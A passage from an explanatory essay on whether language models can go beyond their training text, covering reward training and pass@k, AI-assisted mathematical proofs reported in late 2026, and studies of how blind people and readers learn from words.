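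The pass@*k* formula also gives the chance that a problem will provide a signal. Even with a success rate of one in a thousand, 16 attempts have a 1.6% chance of including at least one success, so 5,000 such problems would produce about 80 groups of attempts with a success to learn from.

In November 2026, Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, measured how much this starting rate matters. The task used five-digit strings and two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds three to the first digit and drops any ten, so 82134 becomes 12134. Three small language models learned both operations almost perfectly. Some versions also saw 100 or 300 examples of the operations in combination. All of them then got the same reward training on problems with two to four operations. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded on new problems,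 before and after the reward stage:

| Examples of combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The two Qwen models knew both operations but learned nothing from reward until they had seen some combinations of them. Gemma improved from zero, apparently because it could already solve a few of the training problems occasionally. Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 tries. In another version of the experiment, models that started with success rates between 0.1% and 0.5% reached 17% to 40%.

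So there is no fixed minimum. Reward training needs some successful attempts to learn from, and whether any occur depends on the number of problems and tries as well as the model. Other experiments fit this. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% with reward training alone. After examples of combined functions had raised accuracy to about 40%, reward training brought it to about 50%. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reward training extended a model's ability from chains of two calculations to chains of three to five, but only if the model had first seen some chains of two. The paper presents this as in tension with Yuan's results, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks, since Yuan's model could already solve many two-function problems given enough tries.

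Cai and colleagues used the same idea on competition mathematics. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed training by reward. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. The solutions are new data, so the gain doesn't come from the objective alone, but a small amount of data was enough to produce it.

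But frequent success isn't always enough. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove this with a small example. A model sees a 1 or a 2, with equal probability, and then writes two digits, but it can't adjust its choice to the number it saw. Writing 1, 1 always earns the reward, writing 2, 2 earns it only when the model saw a 1, and anything else earns nothing.

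Suppose the model writes 1 with probability *p* at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability *p*. If its first digit is 2, it needs another 2 and a favourable prompt, which has probability (1 − *p*)/2. These probabilities are equal when *p* is one third. At *p* = 0.4, starting with 1 succeeds 40% of the time and starting with 2 succeeds 30% of the time, so training moves towards 1, 1, which is always right. At *p* = 0.3, starting with 1 succeeds 30% of the time and starting with 2 succeeds 35% of the time, so training moves towards 2, 2, which is right only half the time. The model with *p* = 0.3 is already rewarded on about a third of its attempts, but most of those rewards come from the worse method.

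Barzilai and colleagues generalise this into a ratio, the chance of success if the model takes a given step divided by the chance if it doesn't. Reward makes the step more likely when the ratio is above 1. If every correct step has a clear advantage throughout training, the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the solution's length. But in parity, the odd-or-even task that gradient descent learns badly, getting one step right barely helps unless all the others are right too. The advantage therefore halves with each extra digit, and the training time grows exponentially. The theory assumes that the model already has every skill it needs and only has to choose among them, so it can't establish whether reward could create a skill from nothing.

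### How to tell sharpening from new skills

Sampling alone can't prove that a model lacks an ability. If it fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3 in 1,024. Researchers could still agree on a number of tries in advance and count an ability as new if the model didn't show it within that many. The answer would then at least not depend on how many tries each study used.

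A more informative test is to measure the model's success rate on each step separately, before and after training. If the improvement on whole problems matches the product of the improved step success rates, reward has made the individual steps more reliable. If the steps were already reliable before training but the model still couldn't solve the whole problem, it has learned to combine them. Qu also suggests giving the base model the first few steps of a correct solution. If it can then finish, it probably had trouble putting the steps together.

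Researchers can also examine the form of the solutions, which a pass@*k* score doesn't show. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reward training, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and could use tree shapes that hadn't appeared in that training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

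But a strategy that first appears during reward training may have been common in the pretraining text. To rule that out for a full-sized language model, researchers would need a model with public pretraining text, such as Olmo 3, and a way to search trillions of tokens for a strategy rather than a particular phrase.

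## What the abilities of current AI systems show

Searching trillions of training tokens for a strategy is hard, but no search is needed for a problem that nobody had solved when a model's training ended, because the training text didn't contain the solution. In November and December 2026, AI systems helped settle three such problems, one dating from 1859.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A standard formula predicts about 78,628 prime numbers below one million. The actual count is 78,498, so the formula is off by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. For one million, that square root is 1,000. Formally, the hypothesis is about where a function called the zeta function equals zero.

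Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model, Claude. He supplied the starting strategy. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, where polynomials replace whole numbers.

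Stepanov's method counts solutions by counting repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If it has a fivefold zero at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most 20 solutions. We can detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives. For example, (*x* − 1)² has a double zero at 1, so its derivative, 2(*x* − 1), is also zero there. But nobody can differentiate a whole number such as 12, so this method doesn't carry over to primes.

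Alpöge's substitute was a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each imitating one repeat. Claude worked out how long the chain should be, suggesting √*X* links for a sum over primes up to *X*, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the work to the right situation and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the rest of the argument. The chains limit how large certain sums over primes can get. A zero on one side of the line Riemann predicted would push those sums past the limit, and a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros on the other side.

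Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker is a small conventional program, not another AI, and applies fixed rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

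A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, but Lean's users had already written the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, their shared mathematics library, and experts had vetted the wording. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to that wording and that several checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the result, a broader version of it, and a 76,000-line rewrite that other Anthropic researchers and Claude posted five days after the original.

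### Two results with less human guidance

An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. If you stretch a plane sideways, points on the horizontal line through the centre move but stay on that line, so the line is an *invariant subspace*. If coordinates can be complex numbers, every operator on a finite-dimensional space of at least two dimensions has one. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether the same is true in a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions.

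On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which Claude, the only named author, answers no by building an operator without one. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that OpenAI had posted a manuscript on a weaker question in September. Claude read it on 5 November and had produced the proof by 14 November, in the version of Claude that works inside Anthropic's office chat. The construction joins copies of small, finite operators with tiny disturbances and takes the limit as they grow. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

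This proof also exists in Lean, in fewer than 4,000 lines. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt it separately and ran three proof checkers, which all accepted it. The audit confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which people had found counterexamples in the twentieth century. As a control, the auditors dropped the condition that the subspace must include its limit points, which makes the theorem false, and the proof stopped working as expected.

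The third problem came from computer science. Suppose a company wants to connect 1,000 towns by cable and knows the price of each of 5,000 possible links. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is a *minimum spanning tree*. Good methods for finding such a tree are old, but no known method both avoided random choices and ran in time proportional to the number of links. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that does on 23 November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

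### What one counterexample refutes

If a system built on text prediction supplies an essential part of a correct solution that its training text didn't contain, that one case is enough to refute the claim that such systems can't go beyond the texts they learned from.

The first condition holds in all three cases. The second seems to hold too, though the Riemann hypothesis is a less clear case. Alessandro Masullo had written a draft proof of some 900 pages without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But the draft became public knowledge only hours after the announcement, and Mowshowitz describes it as a different approach that is far from ready.

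The third condition is the most open to dispute. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone and that Alpöge shaped the work over months. That's a good reason not to credit Claude with the whole proof, but the refutation only requires Claude to have supplied one essential step that wasn't in its training texts. Alpöge credits it with several that went beyond his own command of the subject. Alpöge's account is the main evidence for who did what on the Riemann hypothesis, but the other two results don't depend on it.

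Much of Claude's Riemann proof uses known tools, as most human proofs do, and two days after its release Marcus had seen no new technique or concept come out of it. A critic could therefore argue that Claude only recombined published ideas. But Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in March 2026 that the hypothesis would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If a new connection turns out to have been enough, being able only to recombine known ideas is a very weak limit on what a system can solve.

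The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Tao has since said mathematicians learned almost nothing from the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still takes the central inequality from the Lean code. These complaints concern what people have gained so far and don't show that the method was simple. It would also be odd to explain a proof that nobody can follow as imitation of human writing.

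Another worry is that AI companies may try hundreds of famous problems and announce only the ones their systems solve. Their successes may then show only that some famous problems were easier than they looked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answers that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Naming the problem in advance removes much of the selection bias, but not all of it, because we would have heard less about a failure.

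The results don't refute two narrower arguments. Bender and Koller's argument concerns models trained on text alone, and neither Claude nor Astra is one. Mathematics is also a poor test for a data limit, because its theorems follow from axioms, while the answers to most questions about viruses or the weather don't.

### Which ingredient was responsible

Current AI systems are pretrained to predict text and also trained by reward. They can write long chains of reasoning before they answer, run programs and read new documents. In the Riemann case, the system also had Alpöge's help. Any of these might have removed a limit that training on prediction alone would have left in place.

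Developers could test the contribution of each ingredient by removing one at a time. They could give the same tools and computing time to a model that had been through pretraining but not reward training, then do the same for a rewarded model without Lean. This would show whether the system would have worked without reward training, but not necessarily how much of its success was due to reward training. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems with both reward training and Lean, and none if it lacks either. Removing either one lowers the score by 60 points, so each seems responsible for the entire result, and there is no single way to divide the credit between them.

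The three discoveries were single events rather than controlled comparisons, but a few explanations can be narrowed down. Marcus emphasises Lean and Mathlib, which holds more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. He compares the Riemann proof with the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he says used brute force and didn't generalise to much else.

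Lean can reject a bad step, but this doesn't make blind search practical. The invariant subspace proof is roughly 3,640 lines long, and a search with just two options at each line would face more than 10^1,000 possible proofs. The checker may have been necessary, but these systems also needed a way to propose promising steps, and they used a language model for that. The spanning-tree result shows that people can also do the checking.

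The enormous length of the Riemann proof doesn't show that it is original, because Claude could already produce millions of lines from known mathematics. In Anthropic's earlier project, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude translated a proof of the theorem into Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so Claude did not have to discover one.

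The amount of human guidance varied too. Another of Anthropic's results was a theoretical advance against some encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A cryptographer who reviewed it thought that it came entirely from prompting Claude, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*. Prompting still involves choosing the problem, and an expert who chooses well has already done part of the work, as with GPT-1900's prompts.

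### Traces of prediction in behaviour

If next-token prediction still shapes these systems, their mistakes might reveal it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues looked for such mistakes in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). ("Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it.) One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, so that with a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable piece of English and only 13% when it was improbable.

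This is what one would expect from a predictor that can't read the cipher reliably. Suppose the coded letters fit "mat" ten times better than "sat", but "sat" is 50 times more common in that sentence. Combining these favours "sat" by five to one, which would be a sensible guess on ordinary text but is wrong here. If the predictor works through the letters carefully, it might find that they fit "mat" 10,000 times better, which would favour "mat" by 200 to one overall.

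Reasoning models are trained to do this kind of careful work. In 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* o1 did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still did better when the answer or the task was common, and it wrote less reasoning in those cases. Models have changed so much since o1 that this is poor evidence of how strong the effect is today.

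It's also unclear how much of the effect is due to the objective. Models have, by definition, had less practice with rare answers and rare tasks, and almost any learner does worse with less practice. People also misread improbable words, which is why proofreading is hard. And a preference for probable answers makes some problems harder, but it needn't make them impossible to solve. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, was presumably a very improbable text.

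### Whether strengths follow what can be scored

Reward training works best when a program can score the answer. If the training task sets the limits, current systems should be strongest where scoring is easy, such as mathematics and programming, and weaker where a person has to judge the result. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). In Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that progress where grading is automatic does not carry over to work that requires experiments in the real world.

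The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on more open-ended work, using real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent's result is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that skill stays confined to tasks with automatic scoring. But it doesn't contradict Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. If scores on some set of mathematics problems rose from 20% to 95% over the same period, the gap between those scores and the project scores would have grown from 17.5 to 53.7 percentage points, even though both improved. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

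The rise also doesn't show that skills spread from mathematics to freelance work. Developers may have trained their models on more work of this kind, using people's preferences or another model's judgement as the reward. Better pretraining or tools could also have caused the rise. And an agent can partly check freelance work, since it can see whether its program runs or its file opens.

The gap between AI systems' results in mathematics and in design might come partly from how people count successes, and not only from the training objective. If a system solves a problem in 1% of its tries, 500 tries will almost certainly include a success, and a proof checker will pick it out. The mathematician then announces a theorem, and nobody counts the failures. A client who receives one design from a system with the same success rate has only a 1% chance of getting a good one. The same ability can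 therefore look much stronger in mathematics than in design.

Gaps in the data could also be responsible. A published proof contains the whole argument, but a finished advertisement doesn't record the drafts that the designer rejected or what the client said about them. LeCun's point about experiments is partly about missing data too. Existing text may not contain enough information to establish whether a drug works in patients, but a system that could order a trial and read the results would have new data.

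Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Marcus thinks the methods will help far less outside mathematics, because formal checks are hard to find elsewhere. Both think testing matters, but they disagree about how much important work can be tested, which depends on the work as much as on the learner.

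Some failures on open-ended tasks would remain however an AI system was trained. Suppose two logos both satisfy a client's written instructions, but one is green and the client dislikes green. Nothing in the instructions rules out the green logo, so a human designer could make the same mistake as the system, and either could avoid it by asking the client.

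## What people learn from words and texts

People born blind can't detect colour with any sense, so they depend on others for what they know about colour itself. This makes them a real test of how much a learner can find out about something known only through words, whereas Bender and Koller's octopus was imaginary.

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could make a blind person understand light or colour. He thought that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean the flower's texture (recounted in Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*). Some twentieth-century educational psychologists called blind people's words for visual things "verbalisms" because they believed the words were empty.

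### Words for looking and shining

*There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes some results from the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's 1985 study of blind preschoolers, including a four-year-old called Kelli. When told to look, Kelli held out her hands. But when asked to make sure her mother couldn't see an object, she hid it in her pocket, so she knew that her mother looked in a different way and that a pocket would block it. She also knew that colours belong to physical things, and that sighted people could perceive them but she could not.

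Bedny and colleagues measured how detailed such knowledge can get, which Kelli's behaviour doesn't show. They asked 25 adults who had been blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate pairs of verbs from 1 to 7 for similarity in meaning. Each person rated 2,041 pairs, which took six to eight hours. The verbs included nearly all the common English ones for seeing and for giving off light, along with verbs of touch, sound and movement.

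Sighted people also differ from one another in their ratings, so the researchers collected ratings from 266 more sighted people online. If blindness changes what these verbs mean to someone, the blind participants should differ from the online group more than the other sighted participants do. The blind participants did not differ more on the visual verbs. Blind and sighted participants both distinguished a brief peek from a long stare, a strong blaze from a weak glow, and a steady blaze from a sudden flash. The two groups did differ on verbs of touch and sound, where the blind participants agreed with one another more than the sighted participants did.

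These results are less decisive than they look, because blind people could understand visual verbs through their other senses, as Ostarek and Bottini (2021) point out in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*. Staring takes effort and attention, which anyone can feel. Lights differ in strength and steadiness, as sounds do, so someone who knows the difference between a hum and a bang already has much of what they need to understand how a glow differs from a flash.

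Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, tested whether blind people represent seeing partly through their hands. They had 25 blind and 25 sighted people memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", sometimes with their hands behind their backs. This posture made both groups worse at remembering phrases about taking. The researchers expected it to impair blind people's memory for phrases about seeing too, since they explore the world by touch. Instead, it improved their memory for those phrases, an effect found only in the blind group. The result suggests some link between hands and seeing, but it gives the theory only limited support because the effect was the opposite of the one predicted.

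Sight also seems to make visual words easier to learn at first. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, compared 36 blind children with 72 sighted children with equally large vocabularies. Parents reported that some blind children said visual words before age two, but that blind children as a group were less likely than sighted children to say words such as "blue" and "see".

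### The colour of a particular thing

Colour is a harder test than staring or flashing because it can only be seen. Many blind adults still know which colours are alike, for instance that orange is closer to yellow than to green. Some can reproduce the whole colour wheel, while others get parts of it badly wrong. In one early study described in The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, blind participants said they had learned these similarities from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress to please sighted people.

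Could they be translating colours into other sensations, like the blind man in Locke's story who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet? Ostarek and Bottini describe two brain-imaging studies that count against this. In sighted people, similar colours produced similar activity in a part of the brain that processes colour. In blind people, the similarity appeared in regions associated with language and abstract knowledge instead. So two people can agree about which colours are alike while their brains represent the colours differently. (Brain imaging shows where activity occurs, but not whether the person needs it to answer the question.)

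A person can know that red resembles orange without knowing what colour a flamingo is. Kim and colleagues tested knowledge of particular animals with 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, the researchers calculated how often each group put the two in the same pile. They then measured how closely the groups' results matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

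They also measured how consistently sighted people described their piles, where a higher score means that people used fewer words and agreed on them more. If blind people learn about animals mainly by remembering such descriptions, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe. The results went the other way:

| Feature | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions | Match between blind and sighted sorting |
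|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, and pigs and flamingos in a pink one. Blind participants' sorting showed no such colour groups, even though an animal's colour is much easier to put into words than its outline.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings without hearing one described. This works well for shape and texture but badly for colour, because white animals have little else in common.

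The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30% said that elephants do, a sensible guess about a land mammal. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. For sharks, inference was more accurate than sight. About 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, compared with 20% of the sighted. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

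Blind people's trouble with animal colours seems to reflect a data limit, since a flamingo's colour doesn't follow from its being a bird. But people do mention that flamingos are pink, so blind people might learn the colour from language. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition* that sighted people's language is a poor guide to animal colours. But Campbell and colleagues cite a study in which statistics about word use predicted how both blind and sighted people matched animals to colours, and predicted blind people's matches better.

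Learning from text is difficult partly because people tend not to state the obvious. They say "green banana" when a banana isn't ripe but seldom call a ripe one yellow. Some modest-sized language models name the colour people mention more often, so they get the banana's colour wrong, according to Hauptman, Keil and colleagues in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). Larger models do better. GPT-4 answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, a kind of salamander.

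If a model can get these answers from text, the text contains enough information about animal colours. Blind people may hear too little about these colours, or have too little reason to remember them. Ostarek and Bottini note that an animal's colour rarely matters to a blind person, while a fruit's colour can help them judge whether it is ripe, and that blind people know the colours of fruits and vegetables fairly well. So the data doesn't strictly limit what a learner can know about animal colours, at least when the learner has as much text as GPT-4.

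### Why things have the colours they do

Two lemons are probably the same colour, and so are two stop signs, but two cars often aren't. You can work this out without knowing what colour any of them is, because lemons grow by the same natural process, stop signs have to be recognisable, and cars drive equally well in any colour.

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested what 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people knew about colour (summarised in Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). When asked to name a common colour for a banana, half of the blind group said yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted group. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought two books were less likely to match.

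Participants might have heard people talk about strawberries and stop signs, so the researchers also invented some objects. They described an island with an unknown civilisation, where an explorer finds objects such as a green gem that the islanders use for power and a yellow device that sprays chemicals in the home. Participants then judged whether the next object of that kind would be the same colour. The blind and sighted groups again gave similar answers, even though nobody had seen or read about these objects before, so this counts as success on new problems by the definition used here.

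The blind and sighted groups also gave similar explanations. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group said the colour was a convention, and about a quarter said it made the object easier to see. Sometimes a blind person got the colour wrong but still reasoned well. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes one who said polar bears are black and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm.

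So the blind participants often didn't know the colour of a particular thing but understood why things have colours. Language models showed a similar difference when researchers removed text from their training data. They coped better without examples of a rare grammatical construction than without facts about viruses. A learner has to encounter an isolated fact directly but can infer a general principle from many different conversations. People reveal something about how colour works when they choose paint, complain about a faded shirt or look for their car in a car park.

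Hauptman and colleagues tested a principle of this kind by asking 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours an object has. They used 30 pairs of manufactured objects with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, bright colours help one object serve its purpose but not the other.

Blind people guessed more colours for objects that benefit from having many, and the effect was about as large as in sighted people. A separate group had rated how helpful it is for each object to have many colours, and these ratings correlated with the guesses of both blind (0.82) and sighted (0.84) participants. But blind and sighted participants explained their guesses differently. For example, a sighted participant said the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said such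 books are for children and colours grab their attention.

The sighted participants still agreed with other sighted people somewhat more than the blind participants did (average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59). People can get close to the answer by inferring it from an object's purpose, but someone who has seen many instruction manuals doesn't need to infer it.

### Language models and the senses

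GPT-4 answered the same questions about the number of colours. Like both groups of people, it assigned more colours to objects that benefit from them. Its estimates correlated with those of individual people, whether blind or sighted, at about 0.5 on average. Some were strange, particularly the one for scrapbooking tape, which was far higher than people's estimates.

The researchers also looked at differences within pairs, such as how many more colours a fairy tale book has than a manual. GPT-4's estimates of these differences correlated at 0.6 with the blind group's averages, but at only 0.23 with the sighted group's, which was too low to rule out chance. That would make sense if people and models that can't look at objects rely on similar clues.

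GPT-4 may not have reasoned from an object's purpose in the way blind people seem to. Hauptman and colleagues think it may have had enough text to rely mostly on remembered descriptions. Its explanations don't settle the matter. When asked about instruction manuals, it replied that "most I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text, but a text-only model can't have seen any. The experiment also may not test learning from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* places GPT-4 among models that learn from both language and images.

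*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's ratings of about 4,400 English words with ratings from language models. The ratings covered, for example, how pleasant the thing each word names is, how much people experience it by sight or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet with it. The models matched people best on features that don't involve the senses or movement, such as pleasantness. They matched less well on the senses, and worst on movements of the body. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings.

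This fits the idea that text leaves some things out, but low agreement could have other causes. As with the banana, the information may be in the text without the model having extracted it. Comparisons between finished commercial models also can't isolate the effect of images. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (the 2024 study) suggests that models can extract more, since it found that they carry clear information about how people judge sensations. When GPT-4 named colours from their numerical codes, it divided them up differently in Russian and in English, so its answers depended partly on the language.

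Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, gave a rating task like Xu's to 17 people who had been blind from early life and 17 sighted people. Participants rated 100 Dutch nouns from 0 to 5 on how much people experience them through each sense. The blind group's average for vision was 4.09 and the sighted group's was 4.36, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The blind group rated touch clearly higher than the sighted group did (3.35 against 2.74).

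So a learner can give roughly the usual ratings for vision without ever having seen anything. The groups were small, however, so the study might have missed a modest difference. The question was also about what people in general experience, so it measured knowledge of other people's senses. The higher ratings for touch suggest that participants' own experience still affected their answers.

### Remembering a text and understanding what it describes

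The studies of blindness are about what words leave out. Learners may also be limited by what they do with the words they get, which is the subject of research on reading.

The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished two things a reader can take away from a text. The *textbase* represents what the text states. The *situation model* represents the situation the text describes, and the reader builds it by combining the text with other knowledge. In *Text Comprehension, Memory, and Learning* (1994), he illustrates the difference with a short passage about babies born with a septal defect. The passage explains that their blood looks purple because it can't get rid of enough carbon dioxide through the lungs.

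A pupil can remember the passage and correctly answer "What colour is the blood?" without knowing what has gone wrong. Another pupil knows that the septum is the wall between the side of the heart that pumps used blood to the lungs and the side that pumps fresh blood to the body. If the wall has a hole, some used blood can cross over and go round the body again without passing through the lungs. This pupil can also say what a surgeon should do, which the passage doesn't mention.

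A situation model is much like the world model that researchers look for in neural networks, such as a representation of the Othello board inferred from a list of moves. Researchers also test for the two in similar ways. A reader can recall the sentences with only a textbase, so researchers test for a situation model by asking questions that the text doesn't answer directly.

### The same text with a different task

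In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) tested whether how deeply people understand a text depends on what they do with it, and not only on the text itself. They asked 14 eighth-grade pupils, aged about 13 or 14, to read a passage on blood circulation and explain each line to themselves after reading it. Another ten pupils read the passage twice without being prompted to explain it.

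A pupil who reads that the septum divides the heart into two sides might say that it must be there to stop the blood from mixing. This explanation adds a purpose that the text leaves out, and helps the pupil understand what a hole in the septum would do.

Pupils who received the prompts improved more between tests taken before and after the reading. The prompted pupils who explained the most all ended up with a correct model of the circulation, while many of the others did not. This second result is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because nobody assigned pupils to explain more or less. Those who explained the most may have been keener or better at biology to begin with.

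Many other studies have followed that small one of 24 pupils. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier studies. Prompts to self-explain raised test results by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move a student from the middle of the class to above about 71% of it. The comparisons include students solving problems or studying worked examples as well as reading texts.

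Explaining takes time, so part of the benefit may come from spending longer on the material. Even then, the difference would have come from what readers did with the text, since the text was the same. Many readers learned more from it when prompted to explain it, so the unprompted readers had not reached a data limit.

However, the task didn't determine how deeply the pupils understood the passage. The unprompted pupils were free to explain it to themselves. Asking for an explanation makes a reader more likely to build a good model of the situation, but some readers build one without being asked, and others don't even when prompted.

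Writers can also make readers work harder by leaving things out. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) gave pupils versions of a text about heart disease that differed in how fully they spelled out the connections between statements. For instance, "The wall of the heart had a hole. The baby's skin looked blue" leaves the reader to work out the connection, while a fuller version would explain how the blood mixes.

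Pupils who knew little about the subject learned more from the version that spelled everything out. Those who already knew a lot did better with the version that left the most gaps, but only on questions that required a situation model, such as new problems to solve. The researchers think the gaps forced these pupils to use what they knew, whereas a smooth text let them read along without thinking much.

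This experiment changes the data as well as what the reader has to do, and its result conflicts with the expectation that more information produces more learning. Frydenlund's networks similarly did better with the road maps when some of the towns were hidden. In both cases, leaving something out helps only a learner that can work out what is missing. A pupil who has never heard of the septum can't fill the gap and learns less, so the best text depends on what the pupil already knows.

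### From readers to machines

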